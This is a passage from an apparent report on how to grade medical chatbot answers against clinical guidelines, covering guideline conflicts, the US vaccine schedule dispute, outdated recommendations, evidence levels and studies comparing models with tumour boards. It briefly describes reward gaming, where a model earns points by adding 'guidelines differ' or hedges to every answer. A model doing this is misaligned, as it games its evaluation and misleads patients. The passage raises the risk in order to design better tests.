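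Guideline bodies can also interpret the same trial differently. SPRINT, a large American trial, reported in 2015 that people treated to a lower blood pressure had fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events. Philip and colleagues found 27 guidelines published from 2016 onwards. Fourteen discussed SPRINT, but only the American one lowered its threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure because of it. The others had some reason for caution, since SPRINT enrolled only people over 50 at raised risk and excluded those with diabetes, so it could not show how a lower threshold would affect everyone else.

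The dispute over chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) is sharper. NICE tells clinicians not to offer graded exercise therapy, a programme of steadily increasing activity. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments for the public health insurers, took a more favourable view of it. *ARCagent* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for the illness, also records that the two bodies drew different conclusions about talking therapy from the same trial data. Whether exercise therapy helps or harms these patients is a question of fact, and the answer is unlikely to differ between countries. If the two bodies disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, but a grader has no independent way to tell which.

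Values explain more of the conflict over mammograms. Screening women in their forties prevents some deaths but causes many false alarms, and the USPSTF has itself changed its position on whether the benefit outweighs the harm. It recommended screening from 40 in 2002, made it an individual decision for women under 50 in 2009, and returned to 40 in 2024. *Should women under 50 be screened for breast cancer?* notes that the 2002 statement included younger women even though the panel found the strongest evidence of benefit between 50 and 69. New data contributed to the later changes, but each time the panel also had to decide how much benefit was enough to recommend screening.

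Cost and the health system matter most for drugs and equipment. In Philip and colleagues' comparison, 63 per cent of guidelines from low-income countries recommended a diuretic, a cheap type of drug, as the first treatment for high blood pressure. Guidelines from rich countries more often let the doctor choose among several types. The International Society of Hypertension writes "essential" recommendations for places with few resources and "optimal" ones for everywhere else, so a single document can give two answers, depending on the setting.

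Guidelines also differ because specialists write for the organ they treat. The Chinese cardiology guidelines recommend four types of drug together for heart failure. The kidney guidelines emphasise three for chronic kidney disease, and a patient may well have both conditions. On Zadrozny and Garbayo's test, this looks like a disagreement rather than a contradiction, because the cardiologists' four types include the kidney specialists' three. An answer recommending all four could pass under both guidelines, but one recommending just those three would pass only under the kidney guidelines.

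Some guidelines share a goal but differ in how to reach it. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero et al., 2026) compares American guidance on osteoporosis with that of German-speaking countries. Both aim to treat people who are likely to break a bone. The American guideline combines bone density with FRAX, a risk calculator that uses about ten facts about the patient. The German-language guideline has its own calculator, which uses bone density, sex, age and about 50 other facts. If a grading key required the local calculator, a reply that told a patient in Munich to ask for a FRAX score would fail. If the key required only a recommendation for a fracture-risk assessment, the reply would pass in both places. Rewording the key would not help when one calculator puts a patient above the treatment threshold and the other puts the same patient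 below it.

### American vaccine advice since 2025

In the United States, a grader may have to choose between the government's vaccine schedule and the medical profession's. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, had published a single schedule since 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pediatricians urge Americans to stick with previous vaccine schedule despite CDC’s changes* (2026). In 2025, under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the CDC stopped recommending the Covid-19 vaccine for all children. In January 2026 it cut the number of diseases covered by routine vaccination from 17 to 11. The Academy kept 18 diseases on its own schedule. A dozen medical organisations endorsed that schedule, and California's health department told families to follow it.

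A parent might ask whether a healthy two-month-old needs the vaccine against rotavirus, a gut infection. The Academy recommends it for every baby. The CDC's January schedule made it optional for most, but the Academy sued and a court order blocked the cuts. In August, WTOP News' *Childhood and Teen Vaccinations* (2026) reported that the CDC was "technically still using" its 2025 schedule, under which the vaccine is routine. That month, President Trump signed an executive order leaving the decision about the rotavirus vaccine to parents and doctors together, according to Cancryn and Owermohle's *Trump signs executive order aimed at reducing number of recommended childhood vaccines*. The order directed federal agencies to review their recommendations but did not end the court case.

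The dispute was still open in late 2026. In March a federal judge in Boston had suspended most of Kennedy's appointments to the committee that votes on federal vaccine recommendations, and the votes its members had cast. On 6 October a government lawyer asked an appeals court to lift the suspension (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). One appeal judge said he couldn't tell what authority the order was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. Meanwhile the committee could not vote. Kennedy had not appointed replacements, although the CDC had invited nominations, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. A coalition of states was challenging the cuts in a separate case in California.

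If a grader treated the official position as correct, the right answer about rotavirus would therefore have changed in January and changed back when the court intervened, although the evidence about the vaccine had not changed at the same pace. In August, the grader would have had to decide whether a court order or an executive order counted as the official position.

It is better to judge a recommendation by how the body reached it. Guidelines deserve some deference because an expert panel has reviewed the evidence, and an executive order involves no such panel. The Los Angeles Times reported that most of Kennedy's changes also lacked the thorough scientific review that used to come first. An evaluator could require a published evidence review before accepting any recommendation into an answer key, and should set that condition before seeing which bodies it excludes, to avoid simply choosing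 the advice they prefer.

That test applies to individual recommendations, so it may not always favour the Academy. For HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, the CDC's January schedule recommended one vaccine dose and the Academy recommended two. Several recent studies have found that one dose protects as well as two, although no manufacturer had a licence for a one-dose course in the United States. A grader who rejected the whole federal schedule would mark down a one-dose answer despite this evidence.

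Official status does settle some questions, such as whether insurers must cover a vaccine. Most private insurers have to do so only if the federal committee recommends it. The committee had not voted on Moderna's new flu vaccine, which regulators approved in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over. A chatbot that told a 60-year-old he could get a free dose could therefore be wrong, even if doctors agreed that he should have it.

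### How a grader can score a disputed question

One option is to specify a jurisdiction. For example, the question could state that the patient lives in England, and the answer key could follow NICE. The grader then has a definite answer to mark against. This suits conflicts that come from differences in costs or health systems, where the right answer depends on the patient's location.

If the evaluator doesn't state which country a grading key is meant for, patients in other countries may be poorly served. Bui and colleagues describe a chatbot that gave Indian women advice on sexual and reproductive health. When researchers graded it with HealthBench, it lost marks for dietary advice that didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States, and for breastfeeding advice that omitted American federal law. Developers who used such a key as a reward would train the model to give everyone American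 answers. Bergamaschi and colleagues warn that models may already favor American answers because so much of their medical training text is American.

Many evaluators grade against one country's standards without saying so, by translating an existing test and keeping its answers. Two benchmarks, for example, translated questions from a Spanish medical licensing exam into other languages and kept the Spanish doctors' answers. Evaluators also can't reliably infer the country from the language, because a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires.

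Professionals disagree on whether the answer should vary. Bui and colleagues asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should answer a medical question the same way in every language or adapt to the culture. Anthropologists favoured adapting. The 170 medical professionals were divided: the Americans leaned slightly towards adapting, while the Germans and Spaniards did not. The survey measured only preferences, and nobody has tested which approach serves patients better.

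A more lenient grader accepts any answer that a recognised body supports. The reply to the 43-year-old woman then passes whichever country she lives in, and this leniency is reasonable when panels differ only in their values. But it can make the test poor at separating good models from bad ones. For breast screening, three starting ages (40, 45 or 50) and three first intervals (one, two or three years) make nine combinations. Seven of them have support from at least one of the bodies compared in *Breast cancer screening and early diagnosis in Chinese women*, the NHS, the USPSTF in its current statement, or the American College of Radiology, so a model that picked at random from the nine would pass 78 per cent of the time.

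Leniency also lets a model combine parts of different guidelines into a plan that none of them supports. It could tell the man with a reading of 134/84 that he has hypertension, which is right under the American guideline, and that he doesn't need a drug, which is right under NICE. But no body in the table would recommend leaving a man with diagnosed hypertension and a high risk of stroke without a drug. To catch this, the judge would have to match the whole reply to a single guideline rather than mark each criterion separately.

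Finally, the grader can require the reply to state the disagreement. *ARCagent* works this way, and its designers keep a register of known conflicts about ME/CFS. A person who asks "can I exercise?" should get both the NICE and the IQWiG positions. This seems right when bodies read the same trials differently, since choosing one position would hide real uncertainty from the patient. But somebody has to keep the register up to date, and the reply is longer and leaves the patient with more to decide.

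If developers train a model on this rule, they also need questions on which the guidelines agree. Otherwise the model could earn the points by adding "guidelines differ" to every answer. In one such case from the *ARCagent* tests, all the sources consulted oppose graded exercise, and the system should give one position without declaring a conflict.

An accurate description of a disagreement can still mislead if it gives both sides equal weight. A paediatrician quoted by WTOP News said that the split between the CDC and the Academy was already leading to fewer vaccinations. Under a good key for the parent's rotavirus question, a reply that recommended the vaccine and briefly explained why federal advice had changed would probably earn full marks, while one that presented the executive order and the Academy's schedule as equally well-supported opinions would lose marks.

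## Where guidelines are out of date, silent or weakly supported

Even after graders choose which body's guideline to use, a recommendation in it may be out of date because of newer studies, or may never have been supported by a trial. Guidelines have no recommendation at all for many questions a patient might ask.

### How quickly recommendations expire

The best-known estimate of how quickly guidelines go out of date comes from a study of 17 guidelines that the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) issued in the 1990s. In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Paul Shekelle and colleagues surveyed the original panel members and searched for newer evidence up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could not reach a conclusion about the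 last. They estimated that a tenth of guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and half after 5.8. AHRQ (2002) then advised withdrawing almost half of the set.

Graders build answer keys from individual recommendations, so a figure for whole guidelines is of limited use. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* cites a Spanish study in which 20 per cent of recommendations became outdated within three years. The researchers sampled 113 recommendations from four national guidelines and repeated the literature searches behind them. They found that 92 per cent were still valid after one year, 86 per cent after two years and 78 per cent after four.

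A recommendation counted as outdated there if a published study could prompt an update, and most of these studies changed the quality of the evidence, not what a doctor should do. New evidence reversed only one recommendation, about drugs for depression. An answer key built from four-year-old guidelines would therefore contain far fewer wrong answers than the 22 per cent suggests.

However, the Spanish team counted from the date of the literature search, which comes some time before a guideline is published. In *The Utilization of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses in Stroke Guidelines*, the newest systematic review that a guideline cited was typically two years old. If a panel's search were also two years old at publication, about one in seven recommendations would already be outdated at the rate the Spanish team found.

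Even strong recommendations can go out of date. In *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice*, Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) checked what happened to 619 strong recommendations from 11 American heart guidelines in the next edition of each. The guideline panels kept 80 per cent, weakened or reversed 9 per cent, and left out 11 per cent. The share kept ranged from 15 per cent in one guideline to 94 per cent in another, so the average is a poor guide to any particular topic.

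Panels were more likely to keep recommendations that had stronger evidence. Neuman and colleagues found that panels kept 90.5 per cent of strong recommendations supported by several randomised trials, and 73.7 per cent of those supported only by expert opinion.

These figures combine changes that affect grading differently. An old answer key is too strict if the panel has since weakened "do this" to "consider this", but if the panel has reversed itself, the key gives points for something doctors should now avoid. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* includes only the serious cases, where the latest edition advises against a practice that the same body used to recommend, without replacing it with a new recommendation.

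Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, compared 308 pairs of successive guideline editions and sorted 1,709 changes into 12 kinds. Panels changed a dose or schedule in 152 cases and the strength or certainty of a recommendation in 149. A grader who checked only that the new edition still recommended the same drug would miss both kinds of change.

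### Aspirin from 2016 to 2022

The USPSTF's advice on aspirin shows how an outdated answer key affects the grading of particular answers. In April 2016 the Task Force recommended daily low-dose aspirin for many people in their fifties who had never had a heart attack or stroke but had at least a 10 per cent chance of one within ten years. It left the choice open for people in their sixties and issued an I statement for those of 70 and over.

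The results of three large trials then came out in August and September 2018. The largest, ASPREE, followed 19,114 people in Australia and the United States, most of them over 70, for nearly five years. Those who took aspirin had about as many heart attacks and strokes as those who took a placebo, but more major bleeds (8.6 a year per 1,000 people, compared with 6.2). The Task Force published a draft revision in October 2021 and the final one in April 2022, 43 months after the ASPREE results.

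The table shows both editions for three patients who have a 12 per cent ten-year risk and no unusual risk of bleeding.

| Patient's age | USPSTF, April 2016 | USPSTF, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | B: start aspirin | C: decide individually |
| 63 | C: decide individually | D: do not start |
| 72 | I: evidence insufficient | D: do not start |

Suppose an evaluator wrote an answer key in 2020 from the 2016 edition, which was still current. A reply telling the 55-year-old that the benefit and the bleeding risk were close, and that he should discuss aspirin with his doctor, would have failed because it didn't recommend aspirin. "Don't start" would have failed for the 63-year-old because it left him no choice. It would also have failed for the 72-year-old because the Task Force considered the answer unknown at his age, although ASPREE had by then tested aspirin in thousands of people that old.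 All three replies match the 2022 edition. A model that repeated the 2016 edition would have received full marks until the Task Force replaced it.

The error would not have lasted as long if the criterion had come from a different guideline. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association advised against routine aspirin for people over 70 in March 2019, six months after the trial. An evaluator who compared each criterion with the newest guideline from any recognised body would have noticed the conflict then, even without reading the trial.

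A guideline's official status doesn't show whether it is up to date. The American cardiology bodies review new data twice a year and usually revise the full text of each guideline about every five years, but they treat it as current until they publish a replacement (AHA/ACC, 2016). Many societies don't announce a schedule. *Is there a standardized practice for the development of international ulcerative colitis* examined bowel-disease guidelines from around the world and found that they were five years old on average, the oldest was 11, and only three of the societies gave a timeline for the next update.

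Cancer guidelines can be updated faster. *High-precision information retrieval for rapid clinical guideline updates* traced 22 new treatments that entered German cancer guidelines between 2022 and 2024. Recommendations based on a phase III trial, the large trial that usually comes last before approval, appeared an average of 1.7 years after the trial was published, compared with three years for those based on smaller, earlier-phase trials.

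*Why all clinical guideline recommendations are ‘Conditional’* estimates that about ten years pass between the first plans for a decisive trial and the revised recommendation. By then, ordinary care may have changed so much that the recommendation no longer fits it well.

### Living guidelines

Some bodies now publish living guidelines to shorten the wait for updates. Their staff search continuously for new evidence and revise individual recommendations as it arrives, instead of redoing the whole document every few years. The approach spread during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 16 June 2020, British researchers announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among hospital patients who needed oxygen. WHO published living guidance recommending steroids for severe cases on 2 September, 11 weeks later.

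In *Lifespan of COVID-19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues followed all 1,182 recommendations in NICE's 26 living guidelines on Covid-19 from March 2020 to August 2022. On average, NICE published the new version of a recommendation 29 days after deciding to update it. That is very quick, but it excludes the time between a trial's publication and NICE's decision to act on it.

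The median recommendation lasted 739 days, compared with about five years for NICE's ordinary guidelines. New evidence explains only part of the difference, because more than half of the recommendations concerned how to organise services during the pandemic, and NICE often withdrew these. The figure for drug recommendations, a median of 335 days, is more useful to a grader. Half of an answer key copied from them would have been out of date within a year, so a living guideline helps only if someone also updates the key.

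Among these recommendations, those based on quantitative evidence lasted a median of 321 days and those based on the committee's consensus lasted 739 days, the opposite of the pattern in Neuman's heart guidelines. This is probably because drug trials were arriving every few weeks, while hardly anyone was running trials on the questions that committees had settled by consensus. A recommendation can last for years because it is right or because nobody has tested it, so its age alone doesn't show that it is right.

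Few topics get this much attention. McFarlane and colleagues attribute part of NICE's speed to an expert panel it could convene when needed and data other organisations had already collected. They suggest keeping only some recommendations in living form, chosen by how soon they are likely to change. Most of the guidelines an evaluator might use will probably stay on the slower cycle.

### How much of a guideline rests on trials

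Even in cardiology, one of the best-studied fields in medicine, few guideline recommendations have the strongest grade of evidence. Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues (2019) examined 51 American and European guidelines in *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association*. Both sets grade evidence as level A (several randomised trials or one large one), level B (a single trial or observational studies) or level C (expert opinion). Only 8.5 per cent of the American recommendations and 14.2 per cent of the European ones reached level A.

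Two later counts give similar results. In *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) examined 76 heart guidelines, some of which had been counted before, and found no clear trend over 12 years. In *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, Valderrama, Gochi and colleagues (2026) counted recommendations from the two main American societies for heart and chest surgeons.

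| Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| American heart guidelines, 2008–2018 (Fanaroff and colleagues) | 2,930 | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| European heart guidelines current in 2019 (Fanaroff and colleagues) | 3,399 | 14.2% | 54.8% |
| American and European heart guidelines, 2013–2024 (Gomes and colleagues) | about 10,900 | 14.1% | 46.0% |
| American heart and chest surgery, 2006–2025 (Valderrama and colleagues) | 714 | 7% | 47% |

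The level A column slightly undercounts recommendations backed by trials, because a recommendation with a single ordinary trial behind it gets a B. Since 2015, American guidelines have marked which Bs are based on randomised trials, and about a quarter of the Bs in those guidelines are. If the same were true of the older guidelines, a little over a fifth of American heart recommendations would have some randomised evidence behind them.

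Panels often give firm instructions without strong evidence. Half of the European recommendations that tell doctors plainly to do something or not to do it rested on expert opinion alone, as did 38 per cent of the American ones. A grader who counts the omission of any strong recommendation as an error is therefore often enforcing a committee's opinion. Fanaroff and colleagues also compared 16 American guidelines with their earlier editions and found that ten had fewer level A recommendations than before.

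Figures for how well guidelines are supported depend heavily on the topic and on the definition of support. McAlister, van Diepen and colleagues (2007), in *How Evidence-Based Are the Recommendations in Evidence-Based Guidelines?*, found that 68 per cent of 338 recommendations on diabetes, cholesterol and blood pressure cited randomised trials. Doctors treat these conditions with pills, which are easy to compare with a placebo, and citing a trial is a much looser test than level A. Operations are harder to compare with a placebo. Valderrama and colleagues found no level A recommendations in half of the surgical guidelines, even after excluding seven guidelines that relied on expert opinion.

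A recommendation can be right without a trial to support it. No ethics committee would approve a trial that withheld blood transfusions from patients who were bleeding to death, and no doctor needs such a trial to know that they should be given. But without trials, it is harder to tell whether a recommendation is obviously right or merely customary. How a panel searches for evidence could help distinguish the two. Gomes and colleagues found that 45 of the 47 European heart guidelines did not report a systematic search.

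### Questions that guidelines leave open

Sometimes a panel looks for evidence and reports that there isn't enough, as the USPSTF did in its April 2024 statement on breast screening. Dense breast tissue makes tumours harder to see on a mammogram, so a woman of 48 with dense breasts and a clear result might ask whether she should also have an ultrasound or MRI scan. The Task Force issued an I statement on this question, meaning it had too little evidence to tell whether the extra scans would do more good than harm.

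An I statement recommends neither for nor against the scan, so it would be equally wrong to tell her that she should have one or that she doesn't need one. A good reply would explain that the extra scan finds some additional cancers and causes more false alarms, but that nobody has shown whether it saves lives. She could then reasonably choose either way, though she might have to pay for the scan.

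When a NICE committee finds an important gap in the evidence, it can write a research recommendation, which sets out the question it wants researchers to answer. The ME/CFS guideline includes one on which tests could diagnose the illness. A grader can infer from this that a reply offering a reliable blood test for ME/CFS would be wrong. But NICE may also give clinicians consensus-based advice on the same topic, so a grader has to read both before deciding that a question has no answer.

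More often a guideline doesn't mention the question, and the grader has to guess why. The panel may have thought the answer obvious or outside its scope, or it may not have got round to it. Of the changes that Zeng and colleagues collected, 541 were new recommendations, nearly a third of the total, so later editions often covered what earlier ones had left out. When a recommendation disappears, as 67 strong ones did between editions of heart guidelines, the grader also has to guess why. The panel may no longer believe it, or may have dropped it because every doctor now follows it anyway.

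Counts of recommendations can't show how many real questions have an answer, because they include only questions that have one. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, offer an indirect measure. They had a language model turn about 8,500 systematic reviews from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, into questions answerable with "yes", "no" or "not enough evidence". The answer was "not enough evidence" for about 12 per cent of them. The share may well be higher for questions from ordinary conversations, since a topic usually gets a systematic review because somebody thought it important enough to study.

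A chatbot also has to handle problems that guidelines usually leave to the doctor, such as what to ask first. A migraine guideline starts with a patient who has migraine, but a chat might start with "I've had a headache for three days." NICE's headache guideline lists warning signs, such as pain that peaks within five minutes, and a grader can check whether the reply asks about them. The list doesn't specify which question should come first or how many the chatbot can ask before the person gives up.

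Guidelines also often leave out how urgently a person needs care, because most are about treating illness rather than recognising it. A recommendation to treat a chest infection with an antibiotic applies once the patient is with someone who can prescribe it. A person asking a language model for advice at night often mainly needs to decide whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor the next day or wait. Some guidelines on recognising illness do cover this. NICE sorts feverish young children into green, amber and red groups by their symptoms, and it sets deadlines for referring people with suspected cancer.

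Guidelines also give little advice on how to explain things to a particular person. NICE's guideline on shared decision-making has general rules that a grader could check, such as giving risks as "10 in 100" and keeping the same denominator throughout. A reply could follow all of them and still frighten an anxious patient or put the information she needs too far down. To grade these parts of an answer, an evaluator will probably need criteria from clinicians, such as HealthBench's points for responding to a patient's fear of needles, and should label those criteria as opinion in the answer key.

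### What a grader can do about it

The simplest precaution is to date every grading criterion. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council tells guideline developers to mark each recommendation with the date of its last review (*Updating*, 2024), and an evaluator could copy that date into the answer key. The date of the literature search is more useful, because it shows which studies the panel could have seen. With both dates in the key, anyone who saw aspirin advice score poorly in 2020 could have noticed that the 2016 recommendation predated the 2018 trials.

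A criterion's age does not show whether it is wrong. At the Spanish team's rate, an evaluator who discarded every criterion after three years would lose about four valid ones for each outdated one. Shekelle, Eccles and colleagues (2001), in *When Should Clinical Guidelines Be Updated?*, made the same objection to fixed review dates for guidelines, which come too early in fields that change slowly and too late in fields that change quickly. The evaluator could set different deadlines by topic, perhaps a year for new drugs and several years for advice that rarely changes. Even then, the evaluator should check a criterion when it reaches its deadline rather than remove it automatically.

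Evaluators can also let newer evidence override the guideline, but they should set the rules for this in advance, just as NHMRC tells guideline developers to decide beforehand what will trigger an update. NICE may amend a recommendation because of new evidence, including evidence on cost, or safety warnings from regulators. Its staff look for anything that contradicts, reinforces or clarifies existing guidance (NICE's guide to surveillance, 2025).

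An evaluator could turn this into a test by requiring a large trial or systematic review that came out after the panel's literature search, studied patients like the one in the question, and measured an outcome the panel treated as critical. In September 2018, ASPREE would have met these conditions for the 72-year-old but not for the 55-year-old, who was too young for that trial. For him, the evaluator would have had to judge the other two trials.

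Experts disagree about which new studies matter. When the Spanish team asked clinicians and a specialist in guideline methods which studies could trigger an update, their agreement was poor, with a kappa between 0.1 and 0.2, lower than the agreement between HealthBench's physicians about whole replies. Some trials with striking results also turn out to be wrong, and an evaluator who overrides a guideline is making a panel's decision with fewer people and less time.

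NICE's *Interim clinical guideline surveillance process and methods guide 2013* (2013) warned that frequent changes would make recommendations hard to put into practice. In a benchmark, they also make scores hard to compare from year to year. When a qualifying trial appears, it might be better to suspend the affected criterion than to reverse it, so that no answer gains or loses points on that question until the guideline body has responded. This avoids rewarding outdated advice without requiring the evaluator to decide whether the trial or the guideline is right. However, the test then skips the topics where medicine is changing fastest and a model's training is most likely to be out of date.

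Mutisya and colleagues proposed weighting rewards by certainty of evidence. A practical argument for weighting test scores the same way is that recommendations backed by several trials are the most likely to survive into the next edition. But such a test may not distinguish well between models. Wang and Chen asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated model, whether evidence supported each of about 2,600 American Heart Association recommendations. It was right 94 per cent of the time. Only three of its errors concerned level A recommendations, while 101 concerned those based on limited data or expert opinion. If level A recommendations carried most of the weight, even a weak model would score close to 100 per cent.

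Those 101 errors are hard to interpret because the answer key is also least reliable there. An evaluator could report a separate score for each level of evidence. A low score at level A would mean that the model gets well-established medicine wrong, while a low score at level C would mean only that the model often disagrees with the committees, and either could be wrong.

For questions that guidelines leave open, an answer key can give points for admitting uncertainty instead of for a fixed answer. In Wang and Chen's test, GPT-5, a 2025 model, recognised only 37 per cent of the questions whose answer was "not enough evidence", and it was right only 30 per cent of the time when it gave that answer. These figures imply that it gave the answer about 1,300 times when only 1,054 questions called for it. The larger problem therefore seems to be that it was uncertain about the wrong questions, although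 Wang and Chen conclude that it admits uncertainty too rarely. The test's labels also contain some mistakes, because a language model wrote them. Of the 100 labels that the researchers checked, 14 were not fully consistent with the review.

An answer key that counted only how often a model admitted uncertainty would have missed this. It would also be as easy to exploit as a rule that rewards saying "guidelines differ", so the test also needs settled questions on which admitting uncertainty loses points. For example, the 48-year-old's question about an extra scan could appear beside one about whether a 60-year-old should be screened for bowel cancer. The USPSTF gives that screening an A grade, so hedging would be a mistake.

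The points should also depend on why the guideline is silent. An I statement or a NICE research recommendation shows that a panel looked for evidence and found too little. If no panel has looked, the answer may still be obvious. Someone who writes that his chest feels crushed and his left arm is numb needs to be told to call an ambulance, and a reply that begins by discussing the quality of the evidence should fail.

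## Studies in which clinicians compare chatbot answers with a guideline

Doctors began testing chatbots against guidelines soon after ChatGPT appeared, and their studies tend to follow the same pattern. The researchers write a few dozen questions or patient cases, usually about one disease, and give them to one or more models. A few specialists then rate how well each answer matches a guideline, sometimes with a yes or no and sometimes on a scale of three to five levels. The result is a percentage of matching answers or an average rating.

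In an early study, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (2023), Chen, Kann and colleagues tested a version of GPT-3.5 from March 2023. The results are out of date, but they show how much a model's score depends on the scoring rule. The researchers wrote 26 descriptions of breast, prostate and lung cancer and used four different wordings to ask how to treat each one. Oncologists compared the replies with the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres. All 102 replies that recommended a treatment included at least one that the NCCN supported, but 35 of them also included one that it didn't. The model therefore scored 100 per cent on these replies if one correct treatment was enough, and 66 per cent if every treatment had to be correct.

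Chen and colleagues used the NCCN's 2021 guidelines because the model's training data ended that year. This was a fair test of what the model had learned, although a patient asking in 2023 needed current advice. Thirteen replies included a treatment that was not part of any recommended plan. The researchers also checked the newest edition and found that none of these treatments had since become recommended.

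Later studies often give the model the guideline to read. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) wrote 130 questions from 13 American neurology guidelines. GPT-4o answered 60 per cent correctly from memory and 87 per cent when it could search the guidelines. With the guidelines available, it answered 92 per cent of factual questions correctly, but 82 per cent of questions that required applying a guideline to an invented patient.

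### A model and a tumour board with the same score

Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, tested this second step on real patients. They randomly selected 30 people who had had surgery for cancer of the pancreas, stomach or bowel at a hospital in Brandenburg, Germany. After each operation, the hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists who decide each patient's treatment, had recommended what to do next, usually choosing between further treatment, such as chemotherapy, and monitoring.

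The researchers gave GPT-5.4 Thinking a written summary of each case and the relevant guidelines, and blocked its access to the web. They ran every case three times on different days and took the majority answer. One surgical oncologist had worked out what the German guideline recommended for each patient, and another judged whether the model's and the board's recommendations agreed with it. Full agreement meant the same main treatment and the same details, such as the type and length of chemotherapy.

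The model agreed fully with the guideline in 21 of the 30 cases. It differed on details in four and on the main treatment in five. The tumour board also agreed fully in 21 cases, though not all the same ones:

| | Board agreed fully | Board departed |
|---|---|---|
| Model agreed fully | 17 | 4 |
| Model departed | 4 | 5 |

The model departed from the guideline in five of the nine cases where the board did, compared with four of the other 21. Four of its five departures on the main treatment were also in cases where the board had departed. Krollmann and colleagues conclude that both struggled with the same difficult patients. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Both followed the guideline fully in 17 cases. If their departures had been independent, they would have done so in about 15 cases on average, and in 17 or more about 6 per cent of the time.

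Across the 90 runs, the model departed from the guideline on the main treatment 14 times. In six of these, it made a recommendation about further treatment after surgery where the guideline allows either treatment or monitoring. In another four, it failed to recommend further treatment for patients whose risk called for it. In the remaining four, it overlooked a second cancer or the treatment of disease in the lining of the abdomen.

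It is odd to count the first group as major errors. Suppose the guideline allows either chemotherapy or monitoring after an operation for bowel cancer, the answer key lists "monitoring", and the model answers "chemotherapy". The model has chosen a permitted option, and its fault, if any, is the same as with bowel screening for the 78-year-old man: it presented an open choice as settled. The study's scale doesn't separate a model that explained the choice badly from one that chose a treatment the guideline rules out. Krollmann and colleagues acknowledge that more than one recommendation can follow the guideline for the same patient.

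Repeating the comparison with European and American guidelines produced broadly similar patterns, so the German guideline's wording is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. The difficult cases were again those that called for several kinds of treatment or left the choice to the doctor, so an evaluator could not avoid the problem by switching to another body's guideline.

### What two scores of 70 per cent mean

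The board's score makes it hard to say what a good score would be. A model that always made the best choice would also have scored 70 per cent if the board chose best for all 30 patients, but could have scored 100 if all nine of the board's departures from the guideline were mistakes. Such a model's score would probably fall somewhere in between, since doctors depart from guidelines for good reasons, such as a patient's frailty, as well as by oversight. Krollmann and colleagues did not track the patients' outcomes, so their data can't show where.

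A model that scored 90 per cent on these cases would be following the guideline more closely than the specialists did. It could have avoided their mistakes or failed to account for something they knew about the patients. The case summaries recorded other illnesses for only nine of the 30 patients, so the model often lacked the information needed to identify those too ill for the standard treatment.

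The equal scores do not show that the model was as good as the board, because the points came from different cases and only the model had been told to follow a guideline.

Thirty cases are also too few to measure either score precisely. A result of 21 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 52 to 83 per cent. The model did better than the board in four cases and worse in four others, so by a rough calculation either could really be ahead by as much as 18 percentage points.

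Results for smaller groups of cases are even less reliable. The model agreed fully in eight of ten pancreatic cases, eight of ten stomach cases and five of ten bowel cases. Krollmann and colleagues attribute the lower figure for bowel cancer to that guideline's larger number of branches, and the model's answers on bowel cancer also varied more from run to run. But the gap is only three patients, and chance would often produce one that large. Agreement also fell from ten out of ten in stage I cancer to none out of two in stage IV. That trend was statistically significant, but it was one of 13 comparisons and would not be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

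A sample of this size is least informative about rare, serious mistakes. In one case, the model got the main treatment wrong although the board had followed the guideline fully. The true rate of such errors could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to 17 per cent. If a model gave dangerous advice to one patient in 100, about three-quarters of studies with 30 patients would include no examples of it.

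*Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers for 300 patients at a Turkish cancer centre with the tumour board's decisions instead of a guideline. Gemini 2.5, which had the text of an American guideline, agreed fully with the board in 81.7 per cent of cases. MedGemma, a smaller medical model without the text, agreed fully in 57 to 62 per cent, depending on its settings. The two models differed in other ways too, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from the guideline. The two raters were senior members of the same board, though they did not know which model had written each answer.

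### Advice that matches the guideline but not the doctors' judgement

In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked specialists what they thought of a model's recommendations, which the Brandenburg study did not do. The patients were in intensive care in San Diego and were struggling to breathe. Doctors there often have to choose between high-flow oxygen, which delivers a fast stream of oxygen through the nose, and non-invasive ventilation, which pushes air into the lungs, usually through a tight mask. If either fails, the patient may need a tube in the windpipe and a ventilator.

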